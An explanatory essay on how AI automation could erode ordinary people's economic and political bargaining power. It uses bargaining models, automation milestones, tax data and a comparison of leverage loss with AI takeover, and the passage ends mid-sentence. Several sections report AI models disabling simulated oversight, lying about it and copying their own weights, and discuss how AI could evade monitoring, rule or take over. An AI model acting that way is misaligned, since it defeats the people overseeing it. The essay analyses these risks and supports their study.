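# Which AI capabilities would take away ordinary people's economic and political bargaining power

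## What bargaining power is and how a machine can reduce it

Bargaining power, or leverage, is the ability to get better terms because refusing to cooperate would hurt the other side. Even people who own little have it. A factory earns nothing while its workers stay at home, a ministry cannot run without clerks, and an elected government needs votes to stay in office. Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do much of the work that employers, armies and governments now need people for. They would then lose less by refusing people's demands.

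*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites two earlier statements of the idea. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in 2022 that where AI complements people's work, people stay indispensable and keep bargaining power in labour markets and politics. Jan Kulveit and coauthors argued in 2025 that states and economies have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thinking, and that automation removes this reason. Those who share the worry disagree about which work matters. Some expect people to keep their leverage until AI replaces labour across nearly the whole economy. Others think leverage depends on a single block of work, such as engineering and production, logistics, administration or security. A third group doubts that any AI capability would be decisive while people keep their votes, property and organisations.

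Ordinary people could lose their bargaining power even if every machine does exactly what its owner wants. This differs from an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control to pursue their own goals. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, people have to bargain with whoever controls it.

### Where leverage comes from

The more a person or group can hurt others by withholding cooperation, the more leverage they have. The sociologist Frances Fox Piven built a theory of protest on this idea in *Can Power from Below Change the World?* (2008). What she calls interdependent power comes from what people do for others, so someone can hold it without the money, weapons or prestige that most accounts of power list. As an example, she told the sociology magazine *Global Dialogue* that if maids and nannies stop work, the lawyers and accountants who employ them may not be able to go to work either.

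An ordinary person may hold bargaining power in several roles at once. A worker can strike or quit. A soldier or official can refuse orders, and Piven credits protest among American soldiers with helping to end the war in Vietnam. A taxpayer funds the state. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments which raise most of their revenue from AI capital will lose their incentive to look after citizens, and compares them to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. People also have power as customers and voters. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists buying elsewhere, strikes, bad publicity and lawsuits as checks on firms, and voting, protest, civil disobedience and juries that refuse to convict as checks on the state. Even people without jobs can rebel, and Piven points out that others rely on their compliance with the norms of civic life.

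These roles depend on paid work to different degrees. For someone who owns little, tax payments and spending money both come mostly out of wages, so losing the worker's leverage also means losing much of the taxpayer's and the customer's. The ability to vote or block a road does not come from wages. Mohseni's model treats the two cases as different sources of leverage: the other side's dependence on what people supply, and the losses people can impose if bargaining fails. The second depends on how large those losses are relative to what the other side can produce, so a blockade that would ruin a poor state may only inconvenience a very rich one.

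The roles also protect one another. Piven observes that strikes are more likely to win something when politicians hold back the troops because they fear voters who sympathise with the strikers.

Most leverage goes unused most of the time. To use it, people have to recognise that others depend on them, organise, and usually break rules that the stronger side wrote to stop them. They also have to get by without the arrangement they have interrupted, which they depend on too. So the fact that people have leverage is only weak evidence that they will get better terms.

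### Three kinds of workers' power

Researchers have studied workers' leverage more closely than other kinds. Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguished associational power, which comes from acting together in unions, parties and similar bodies, from structural power, which comes simply from workers' position in the economy. Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, a study of labour unrest around the world since the late nineteenth century, adopted this distinction and divided structural power into marketplace power, which comes from scarce skills or a tight labour market, and workplace power, which comes from holding a position where a stoppage halts much other work.

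Car workers had little marketplace power but could still stop production. *Workers' power under global capitalism*, Selwyn's (2007) review of Silver's book, explains that separate workshops in a car plant make components that go straight into assembly. If one workshop stops, the factory stops, and its suppliers may too. The workers' marketplace power was low because the production line had removed much of the skill from their work. Workers at General Motors nevertheless struck in 1936–37, when unemployment was high and unions were weak, and relied on their position in the line, according to the website Revolutionary Socialism in the 21st Century. Textile workers lacked that position because they worked side by side at many similar machines, and the others could carry on when a few stopped.

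Machines affect each kind of power differently. A program that can do what only a few trained people could do before makes their skill less scarce, which reduces their marketplace power. Workplace power can fall if a machine takes over the one job whose holder could stop the production line, but it can also rise, because a plant with few workers may depend heavily on those who keep it running. Piven made a similar point about outsourcing, which makes an employer less dependent on workers at home but more dependent on workers along a long supply chain.

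It is harder to say how machines would affect associational power. In the United States, households with union members earn wages 10–20% higher than households without. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Sharing the economic benefits* attributes this gap to unions winning their members a larger share, though the raw gap cannot show how much of it unions caused. Wright also argued that beyond a certain strength, organised workers start to benefit employers, for instance by cooperating on training and by accepting new technology in return for job security. This gives employers their own reason to tolerate unions, but that reason would weaken if machines made the cooperation less valuable.

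### A worked bargain

Suppose a firm and its workers together produce 100. The firm could still make 40 without the workers, and the workers could earn 10 in total without the firm. Economists call what each side would get without an agreement its outside option. Agreeing creates a surplus of 100 − 40 − 10 = 50. If the two sides split it equally, each gets its outside option plus 25, so the workers get 35 and the firm gets 65.

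An equal split is what the standard theory predicts for two evenly matched sides. The mathematician John Nash's solution, set out in lecture notes by Kudoh (2025), in *Labor Economics B*, is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. With *w* for the workers' pay, that product is (*w* − 10)(60 − *w*), which is largest at *w* = 35. The general formula is short:

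workers' pay = ½ × (output with workers + workers' outside option − firm's outside option)

Now suppose the firm installs machines that could run the plant without workers and make 85. The firm replaces nobody, and output with the workers is still 100, but the surplus shrinks to 5 and the workers get 12.5. Their pay falls by nearly two-thirds because the firm could now run the plant without them.

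| Case | Output with workers | Firm's outside option | Workers' outside option | Workers get | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 100 | 40 | 10 | 35 | 65 |
| Machines could run the plant alone | 100 | 85 | 10 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| Other firms buy such machines too | 100 | 85 | 0 | 7.5 | 92.5 |
| Machines also make the workers more productive | 160 | 85 | 10 | 42.5 | 117.5 |
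| Machines nearly as good alone | 100 | 95 | 10 | 10 (no deal) | 95 (no deal) |

In the fourth, more hopeful case, the same machines raise the firm's outside option to 85 but raise its output with workers by more, so pay goes up. Workers in this model lose when the gap narrows between what the firm makes with them and what it makes without them. A better machine may narrow that gap or widen it.

Miklánek writes in *Game Theory*, a set of teaching slides, that outside options "are not used in equilibrium but determine the outcome". In one exercise, a worker brings a firm 30 euros an hour and could earn 10 elsewhere. The firm could instead hire a second person, who brings in 15 and accepts 5, leaving the firm 10. If the firm and the first worker equally split what they gain over their alternatives, the worker gets 15 euros an hour. Without the second person, the worker would get 20. The firm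 never hires the second person, but the option to do so lowers the first worker's pay by 5 euros an hour. A machine that could make the firm the same 10 euros an hour after costs would lower it by the same amount.

All of this assumes the equal split, which depends on the bargaining rules. In an example from CORE Econ's *Changing the rules*, an employer who moves first keeps 169 and leaves the worker 51, just above the 50 the worker could get by leaving. Different rules could give each of them 110. Where employers already dictate terms like that, workers lose little when machines improve, because they were getting little more than their outside option.

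### One worker and the whole workforce

An employer may easily manage without any one worker but not without all of them. Suppose the workforce in the first case in the table is ten people. If one leaves, the other nine rearrange the work and output falls only from 100 to 98. If all ten leave, it falls to 40. A worker who negotiates alone, with the others' pay fixed, can threaten a loss of only 2 and could earn 1 elsewhere. If worker and employer split the surplus equally, each worker gets 1.5, or 15 for all ten. Bargaining together, they get 35. The work and the machines are the same in both cases, so the difference of 20 is the value of associational power here.

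Mohseni proves that if a buyer can get the same input from any of several identical groups, each group ends up with only its outside option (what it would have without a deal), however badly the buyer needs the input. A coalition that jointly controls the input avoids this result because nobody can undercut it. Mohseni calls this position a chokepoint.

Workers are not fully interchangeable. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. On average, the firms then paid the remaining staff more and were more likely to keep them. The pay rises were concentrated among colleagues in the same occupation as the person who had died. Firms would have had no reason to do this if they could immediately hire equally good replacements. Jäger and colleagues conclude that replacing even one incumbent is expensive, so most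 employees have some bargaining power even without organising. A machine that can do an absent colleague's work can therefore lower the pay of those who remain.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

The bargaining example concerns one firm, which can hire other people if its workers leave. On the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposed three milestones for judging whether a whole sector could do without people. A sector reaches adequacy when its machines can just manage to produce something without humans. It reaches parity when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output.

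Farming has not reached the first of these. If no human could do farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100%. Without the machines, Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other, so workers can remain indispensable even in a sector full of machinery. Chess is at the other end. Cotra calls the human partner there "pure deadweight", because a computer alone now wins more games per dollar than a computer and a human together.

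Workers still have leverage at adequacy, because losing them would be a catastrophe for the sector, though no longer a total one. They also have leverage at parity, which only compares two losses that may both be large. Cotra's yardstick for "full automation" of AI research, a little beyond parity, is that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and see progress slow by less than 25%. With a loss of exactly 25% in the table's first case, the firm's outside option is 75 and the workers get 17.5, which is half of what they had but still more than they could get elsewhere. In the same example, the two sides can no longer reach a deal once the firm can make more than 90 alone, a little before supremacy, because the firm would then have to pay the workers more than they add.

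Cotra judged that AI research had probably not reached adequacy, but that it might have done so without anyone noticing, because nobody would hand a laboratory over to machines that could barely run it. Opinion inside the industry has moved quickly. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, interpret a July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI companies as claiming that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. Even full automation of that research would leave AI far short of self-sufficiency, which Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* defines as the ability to sustain itself and multiply if every human died.

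### What AI can do, what it does cheaply and what is in use

People often run these three together, and each affects leverage differently.

How much a machine reduces workers' bargaining power depends partly on its running cost. In the example, suppose a machine can do everything the workers do and produces the full 100, but costs 60 to run. The firm's outside option is 40, as it was before the machines, and the workers still get 35. If the running cost falls to 15, the outside option rises to 85 and pay drops to 12.5, even though the machine's capabilities haven't changed. A test that records only whether AI can do a task therefore omits the running cost, which an employer would also want to know.

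AI could help with many more work tasks than it is now used for. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI model Claude, compared Claude's actual use in American occupations with "exposure", an estimate of the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software. In computer and mathematical jobs, exposure was 94%, while actual use of Claude covered 33% of tasks. Laws, the need for special software and the need for a person to check the work all slow adoption. For example, Anthropic had not seen Claude authorise prescription refills for pharmacies, although that task was rated fully exposed. Neither figure measures how many workers an employer could do without, because exposure includes tasks that AI would only speed up, and the 33% leaves out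 every AI system but Claude.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) found the same gap. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic work tasks from across the American economy, but the economic effects of AI remained muted.

Reliability may be part of the explanation. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) notes that an AI agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on 70% of tasks, or might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. An employer can hand over work to the first kind of agent but has to keep someone watching the second. Narayanan also divides a technology's progress into four stages: capability, products, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around it. The last stage took 40 years for electricity in factories. Owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines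 with electric power. They benefited only when they rebuilt the factory around the assembly line.

Workers can lose leverage before any machine is installed. In the worked bargain, pay fell while everyone was still at work, because the firm had an alternative to them. How much an uninstalled machine weakens workers depends on how fast the firm could bring it into use compared with how long the workers could hold out. A system that needs two years of rebuilding doesn't help an employer facing a month-long strike. But it may matter a lot in talks over a ten-year contract, or in a decision about whether to train more apprentices.

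## Why losing leverage and AI takeover have different thresholds

An AI takeover and a general loss of leverage could come at different times. AI systems able to seize control could appear while employers still depend on millions of people. People could also lose their bargaining power to machines that always obey orders.

### What a takeover requires

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the broader term "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, the systems must be able to undermine human control, be inclined to do so, and be deployed where they have the chance. Someone might deliberately direct an AI to escape control, but the more common worry is misalignment, in which a system's goals conflict with what its developers intended.

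The capabilities relevant to takeover include an AI's ability to carry out long plans despite obstacles, deceive people, work out what they believe, recognise when it is being tested, evade monitoring and copy itself to new computers. An AI could have all of these and still be unable to lay bricks or dress a wound. Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports a similar lack of consensus about the best warning signs.

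An AI's opportunity to take over depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what it can access and what it has permission to do. A system with access to cloud computing could obtain new hardware to copy itself onto, which a customer service chatbot could not. But the chatbot may affect wages more, because it threatens the pay of everyone in a call centre, while the cloud system may do work that only a few people ever did.

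In laboratory tests, models have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In one study, a model copied what researchers presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still concluded in February 2026 that AI could not cause a loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. That limitation may not last, since the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reached the same conclusion later that year, but it cited the earlier report, so it adds little independent evidence.

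### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running, the AI would have to operate robots that repaired power stations and data centres. To multiply, it might first make its software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. It would then need to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips and build more data centres and power stations. As materials and energy sources ran short, it would have to find others, which would eventually require new science.

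Capability alone would not make AI self-sufficient. If AI could run a power station but people still did the maintenance, AI systems might struggle to build and deploy enough robots in time. Cotra expects a delay of at most a couple of years between capability and widespread use in the AI industry, which has few regulations to slow it and is already trying to automate its own research. In the same post, Cotra estimates that self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

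The definition is useful for thinking about extinction, because AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND found a similar requirement when he studied how AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change to kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. AI would then have to pursue the survivors without the society that had supported it. It would also need extinction as its objective, control of the necessary physical systems, and enough skill at persuasion to get people to help and to hide what it was doing. AI would need less capability to rule people than to kill them all, because it could keep them doing the work it depends on.

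AI self-sufficiency is a poor measure of when people lose leverage. An AI population that needed a few thousand human technicians would not be self-sufficient, but only those technicians could stop it by striking, so its dependence on them would give billions of other people no leverage. Conversely, AI that could maintain its own chips and power plants might still be bad at nursing, and nurses would then keep their bargaining power with hospitals.

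### What loss of leverage requires

Ordinary people lose leverage only if those who now need them can manage without them at an acceptable cost. A typist replaced by a machine can still bargain with employers in other trades if they are short of staff. A general loss of leverage therefore requires AI that can do most of the jobs people could move into, at a price ordinary employers can pay.

An AI's skill at outwitting people contributes almost nothing to their loss of leverage. In the worked bargaining example, a machine that could match the workers lowered their pay only if it was cheap enough to run. The effect would have been the same whether or not the machine could plot against its owner.

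### A small group with obedient machines

A few people could also use obedient AI to seize power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, points out that large projects have always needed many people, and leaders had to persuade them that the project was at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Leaders with an AI workforce would have far fewer people to persuade, and if they also controlled military AI, they might even stage a coup.

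Such a group needs a winning strategy, as an AI attempting a takeover would, but its members can supply part of it themselves. The group needs to replace only the people who could block it, such as soldiers and officials. Bakers and bus drivers might therefore keep all their leverage over employers while losing most of their influence over the state.

80,000 Hours notes that fear of misalignment could deter people from using AI to seize power, because the AI might turn on them. Research that makes AI more obedient lowers the risk of an AI takeover, but it also removes this deterrent.

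| | Loss of leverage | Seizure by a small human group | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI goals | AI needs none of its own | AI obeys the group, even against the law | AI pursues goals that conflict with people's |
| Strategic skill | Very little | High, but people can supply part of it | High enough to defeat people who resist |
| Breadth of work | Most jobs that people could move into | The work of those who could block the group | Fairly narrow at first; very broad if AI is to do without people |
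| Physical capability | Robots, wherever manual workers still have leverage | Enough force to take and hold institutions | People could do the physical work under AI direction; AI needs robots to do without them |
| Deployment | Wide and cheap | Concentrated in the armed forces, government or a leading AI company | Possibly only a few critical systems |
| Who ends up in control | Owners of AI and those who govern | The group | AI systems |
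| Warning signs | Strikes no longer stop output; pay falls behind output; AI companies supply most tax revenue | Military AI answers to one leader; a few insiders keep the best models to themselves | AI deceives its overseers, resists shutdown or copies itself |

Tests for deception and resistance to shutdown would detect only some of these dangers. A model that never deceived anyone and always shut down when its owner asked would pass these tests, but an employer could still use it to keep a factory running through a strike.

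### Could AI rule while it still needed people?

Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. In their exchange, Lee also accepted that AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could affordably replace them. Human conquerors have always depended on the work of the people they ruled, so a ruler that cannot do its subjects' jobs would not be unusual.

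*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) argues that AI could gain power without people losing theirs. The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal. These give their holder power to do things, and one party can gain that kind of power without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich while patients gain years of healthy life. Power over other people is different because it requires someone to be subject to it. An argument that AI will gain power to do things therefore needs a further step to show that it will also gain power over people.

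Bales considers three ways in which people could lose power:

- Domination: AI uses illegitimate control over what people do.
- Incapacitation: people can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or otherwise build a decent life.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

Humanity could be largely disenfranchised without being incapacitated, for example if AI controlled most of the galaxy but left people to run a flourishing Earth.

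AI might want to control people to use their labour or to stop them from shutting it down. But these motives apply only in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Weaker AI could not control people, and much stronger AI would have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. Any AI strong enough to control people might also be strong enough to ignore them, in which case no AI would ever be in the zone.

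The same two motives match the two sources of leverage in Mohseni's model: the other side's dependence on what people supply, and the losses people can impose. So if AI had a reason to dominate people, it would also have something to lose if they refused to cooperate. A takeover at that stage would leave people with some bargaining power, though AI surveillance might make it hard for them to organise.

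An AI ruler might gain more by paying people to work than by forcing them. Suppose willing workers produce 100 and it pays them 30, so it keeps 70. Under force, it spends 10 on feeding them, but sabotage and poor work reduce output to 60, so it keeps 50 and trade is the better choice. If better surveillance raised forced output to 90, the ruler would keep 80 and force would be the better choice. Bales adds that force invites retaliation, that people could fight back with AI systems they still controlled, and that they might form alliances if several AI systems were competing for power. Trade would not guarantee people's freedom, since rich countries have been accused of using it to control poorer ones.

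AI far above the Goldilocks zone could harm people without trying to control them. If it had a goal with no upper limit, such as making as much money as possible forever, it might take the land, energy and materials that people need to live. People couldn't bargain with it, because they would have nothing to offer and no way to hurt it. This danger depends on AI having goals of very wide scope. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI will have such goals, and considers the existing arguments that it will speculative. The paper mostly assumes that AI will acquire power and examines what would follow, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a takeover is.

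### Which could come first?

Some people will almost certainly lose leverage before any AI takeover, because the loss can start once AI is a cheap substitute for a few workers. It is harder to say whether most people would lose leverage before a takeover.

A takeover could come first if software keeps improving faster than robots. AI wouldn't need a robot body to plan, deceive or hack, but employers would still need carers, plumbers and electricians. AI could then become able to seize control while many manual workers had as much leverage as before, or more if their skills were in short supply.

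An AI takeover requires AI whose goals conflict with people's. Such AI may never exist, or developers may detect it in time. People could lose leverage even if AI stayed obedient, because employers and governments would choose to buy obedient AI. 80,000 Hours describes a possible future in which governments no longer depend on taxes from people's work. Elections might continue but come too rarely to influence fast-moving events. And if AI did all economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would achieve little because people would have no labour to withhold and no force to use.

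That is an extreme case, and 80,000 Hours also gives reasons why power might stay spread out. AI may be less powerful than its developers expect, competition may leave many groups with good models, and voters, the media and others with power today will try hard to keep their power.

Even the owners of obedient machines could lose control of them without a takeover. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes firms handing AI one decision after another because each step saves time or money, until people no longer understand the economy well enough to direct it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and coauthors, adds that people might grow richer while this happened. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical reply, considers it possible but unproven that this could happen with partly misaligned AI that does not seek power. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*,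 another sceptic asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and expected AI-run companies to keep returning most of their profits to them. That is a reasonable doubt about owners losing control, but people who own no shares would not receive those profits.

Losing leverage could also make a takeover easier. A coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment* wrote in the same discussion of the paper that the gradual process probably increases takeover risk, though the paper did not work out the connection. One likely connection is that firms and governments give AI more permissions in more critical places as they hand over more work to it. Fear of a takeover, however, could protect people's leverage, because wary employers would deploy less AI.

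People may resist before either outcome occurs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe, each harm reinforcing the next, without serious opposition. Jedlička expects the approach of very powerful AI to cause social upheaval, possibly before the AI arrives, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can start a run on a sound bank. People who expect to lose their leverage have a good reason to use it while they can. The paper relies on historical analogies and does not estimate how often such resistance would succeed, so it gives more reason to doubt any fixed order of events than to expect people to win.

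### Does the difference matter if AI can do everything?

One objection to separating the two thresholds is that AI that could do all human work could presumably also seize power. Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post on adequacy, parity and supremacy supports this objection. Cotra considers the point at which removing people would speed up the whole industry that makes and runs AI, from mines and chip factories to power stations. She argues that by then every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world "if they wanted to".

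Imagine two countries where equally capable machines do all the work. In one, the machines obey their owners, and in the other, they pursue their own goals. Ordinary people have no labour to withhold in either country, but in the first, humans still make the decisions, and people may be able to influence them through votes, courts or shares. The two countries also need different remedies. Making the machines obedient would solve the second country's main problem but change nothing in the first, where they already obey. Giving every citizen a share of the machines' income could help people in the first country, but it would not restrain machines that ignored property rights.

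The objection also applies only once AI can do everything. Leverage can shrink long before then. In the worked bargaining example, pay fell even though the firm would still have lost output if the workers had left. AI might also become able to take over before it can do most jobs, for the reasons given above.

A gap between the thresholds could still be too short to help much. Planned Obsolescence suggests that AI research could go from adequacy to supremacy in about three years, after which the spread of AI through chip and power production would depend mainly on how fast companies could install it and build robots. Workers who lost their leverage during that period would have little time to win new protections. But if robots take decades, as Lee expects, people could have weak bargaining power for a long time while AI was neither self-sufficient nor in charge.

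The objection is strongest against the view that people keep their leverage until AI replaces labour almost everywhere. If that view is right, AI would probably be able to take over by the time people had lost their leverage, and only its goals and the remaining safeguards would prevent a takeover. But if people's leverage depends mainly on one area of work, such as logistics or administration, they could lose it much earlier, to AI that could not take over.

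## The view that only broad replacement of labour is decisive

A task bundle is a group of tasks that one institution needs done together, such as logistics or security. Automating any single bundle may matter less than AI that can replace people almost everywhere. The simplest reason to think so is that displaced workers can move to other trades.

The reasoning extends beyond employers. If AI drove every lorry and ran every warehouse, the government would still need taxes from nurses, builders and engineers, and shops would still need their custom. Those workers could also use their votes and strikes to help the people AI had replaced. If AI did nearly all paid work, the people it replaced would have no other trade to enter and no group with more bargaining power to help them. Most people would lose their wages, and with them their leverage as taxpayers and customers.

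AI companies are aiming for this breadth. OpenAI, for example, wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how such systems might spread through companies and how this would affect everyone else.

### How firms would replace their staff

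Drago and Laine start with large office-based firms. They imagine an AI system that works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee and costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee. Few firms would sack all their juniors at once, because the first systems would have faults. But people retire, resign and win promotion every year, so a firm can shrink its staff just by hiring fewer replacements. As AI improves, the process moves up the company:

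1. Firms hire fewer entry-level staff.
2. They stop hiring at entry level and cut hiring just above it.
3. A recession or a bad quarter prompts layoffs, which remove the lowest layer and begin to reach managers.
4. AI does almost every job in the company.
5. Only the top executives remain, and they direct AI systems.
6. In a few firms, the board replaces the executives too.

Drago and Laine call this pyramid replacement and consider the last stage the most speculative. Competition drives it, because a firm that keeps its staff has higher costs than rivals that don't. Regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow it. Manual workers would be replaced later, since Drago and Laine expect capable robots to take longer to develop than AGI.

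The first stage may have begun. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Revelio Labs that American entry-level job postings fell by 35% in 18 months, largely because of AI. Postings also fall for other reasons, and a freeze on entry-level hiring does not show that firms will later replace their managers.

Workers would find it harder to resist replacement that starts with a hiring freeze. A freeze mainly hurts people who have not yet joined the firm and so cannot strike against it. Existing staff may feel safe while junior jobs go unfilled, and then have fewer colleagues to strike with when their own jobs are at risk.

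Even exceptional talent would no longer protect people's bargaining power. Employers now struggle to identify the best researchers, compete fiercely for them and sometimes find that these researchers care more about their subject than about money. A firm with enough computer chips could run many copies of an AI researcher that works on whatever the firm chooses. Drago and Laine conclude that people with money could buy results more easily than ever, while people without it would find it much harder to rise through their work.

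### Why governments and companies would invest less in people

*The Intelligence Curse* gives two reasons why powerful institutions look after ordinary people. People bring in money, as taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. The first reason helps explain schools, roads and reliable courts, which make people more productive and so increase tax revenue. It also explains why technology companies have offered programmers free meals and laundry. If AI brought in the money instead, this spending would no longer pay for itself.

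Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty, though Norway is an exception. They expect the AI version to be stronger, because oil eventually runs out and needs people to manage it.

One reply is that people will always want humans in some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that somebody still has to pay the teacher. Parents without wages could not, and a government that gained nothing from an educated workforce would have less reason to.

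The argument is weaker on the second reason, people's influence over who stays in power. A government that earns nothing from educating voters may still educate them to win an election. Drago and Laine partly accept this. They think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse, and *The Intelligence Curse* describes economic incentives as powerful over the long run but not absolute. They worry that a country that spent its AI revenue on its people could fall behind countries that spent it on more AI.

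How far a country fell behind by supporting people whose work AI had replaced would depend on how rich AI had made it. Wages are about 60% of the American economy, so if output grew tenfold, paying everyone what they earn today would take only about 6% of it. But Drago and Laine do not expect the economy to grow that much until general-purpose robots arrive. People could therefore be most exposed earlier, when AI had replaced many office workers but the economy had not grown enough to make supporting them cheap.

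### How losses could reinforce one another

*The Intelligence Curse* is mostly about money. *Gradual Disempowerment* applies a similar argument to the economy, culture and the state together, in six steps:

1. These systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
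3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread.
6. If all of them drift the same way, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

Culture affects bargaining power too, though the link seems the least direct, because people need shared beliefs and trusted sources of news to organise. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, and a movement that ruined its followers would eventually run out of them, which limited the damage it could do. An ideology that AI systems wrote and spread would not need human followers, so it would not have that limit.

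Economic and political losses could reinforce each other. Suppose a company replaces staff with AI and earns more. It spends some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and wins weaker rules on automation, which lets it replace more staff. If students and employers expect AI to take over an occupation, they also invest less in training for it before that happens, which makes the remaining workers easier to replace.

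An obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and support everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that this would give the state leverage over citizens, because they would depend on its payments while it would no longer depend on their taxes. It therefore matters who controls the payments and how easily a government could stop them. The warning gives less reason to expect the remedy to fail, since pensioners already live on state payments and still vote.

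The paper does not measure how strong these links are. They could also work in people's favour, as when voters win labour laws that raise wages. The loop is most convincing when people are losing ground in every system at once, because if they were losing in only one, they could use their strength in the others to recover. This supports the view that breadth matters.

### Governments that live on wages

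The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 members, most of them rich countries. Its *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) gives the sources of their tax revenue in 2023, the latest year with final figures. Social contributions are compulsory payments for pensions, health care and similar benefits, mostly charged on pay.

| Share of total tax revenue, 2023 (%) | Personal income tax | Social contributions | Both together | Corporate income tax |
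|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 26.4 | 38.4 | 64.8 | 6.0 |
| United States | 40.0 | 23.5 | 63.5 | 8.6 |
| Japan | 18.3 | 39.1 | 57.4 | 13.9 |
| France | 21.5 | 33.2 | 54.7 | 5.4 |
| United Kingdom | 30.2 | 19.1 | 49.3 | 9.7 |
| Norway | 23.0 | 22.2 | 45.2 | 28.8 |
| OECD average | 23.7 | 25.5 | 49.2 | 11.9 |

The combined column overstates how much wages contribute, because people also pay income tax on pensions, business earnings and investments. In *Disentangling personal income tax revenue in OECD countries*, the OECD (2025) separated these sources for 29 countries. Tax on employees' pay averaged 6.0% of GDP, out of 8.6% for all personal income tax. Applying that proportion to the OECD average suggests that wages directly supply roughly 42% of tax revenue. Taxes on goods and services supply another 31%, and people pay much of that out of wages too.

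Governments still rely on taxing work. In 2024, social contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 countries, and the OECD (2025) reported that governments had raised effective tax rates on labour to meet spending pressures. The OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) describes labour income as the main source of funds for social protection in most countries, and lists technology that might replace workers among the threats to this funding.

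There are some signs of a shift towards capital. Between 2011 and 2023, the share of personal income tax from employees' pay fell in 19 of the 29 countries. Across 135 countries and territories, corporate tax rose from 12.3% of tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026). Most of that rise came before modern AI, so it is not evidence of an intelligence curse.

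If a government came to rely mainly on taxes from AI companies, its revenue might be as large as before, but its reasons for spending would change. Imagine that educating one person costs 100,000 and adds 400,000 to what employers pay for that person's work over a lifetime. Taxes took an average of 35.1% of the cost of employing a typical worker in OECD countries in 2025 (Pinner, 2026, *Labor Tax Wedge Mostly Rose In OECD Last Year, Report Says*). At 35%, the government gets back 140,000, which is 40,000 more than it spent. If AI cut the gain in pay to 100,000, the government would get back 35,000 and lose 65,000 on each student.

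The government would also lose less money if workers went on strike, and more if an AI company carried out a threat to leave. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that multinational technology companies can already move their profits to places with low taxes. Some of the leverage that taxpayers lost could therefore pass to a few companies.

The change might take a long time. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing labour:

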